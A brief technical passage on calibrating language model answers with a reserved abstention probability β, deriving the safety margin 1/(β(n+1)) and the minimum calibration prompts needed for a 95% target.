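The method again requires extra computation for sampling, and it needs labels for several drafts of each calibration prompt. It also has to reserve some probability for declining to answer. In an idealised version, the developer sets this starting probability to a fixed value β. Calibration on n prompts then includes a safety margin of 1/(β(n + 1)), which can't exceed α. For a 95% target (α = 0.05), β = 0.1 requires at least 199 calibration prompts, and β = 0.01 at least 1,999.
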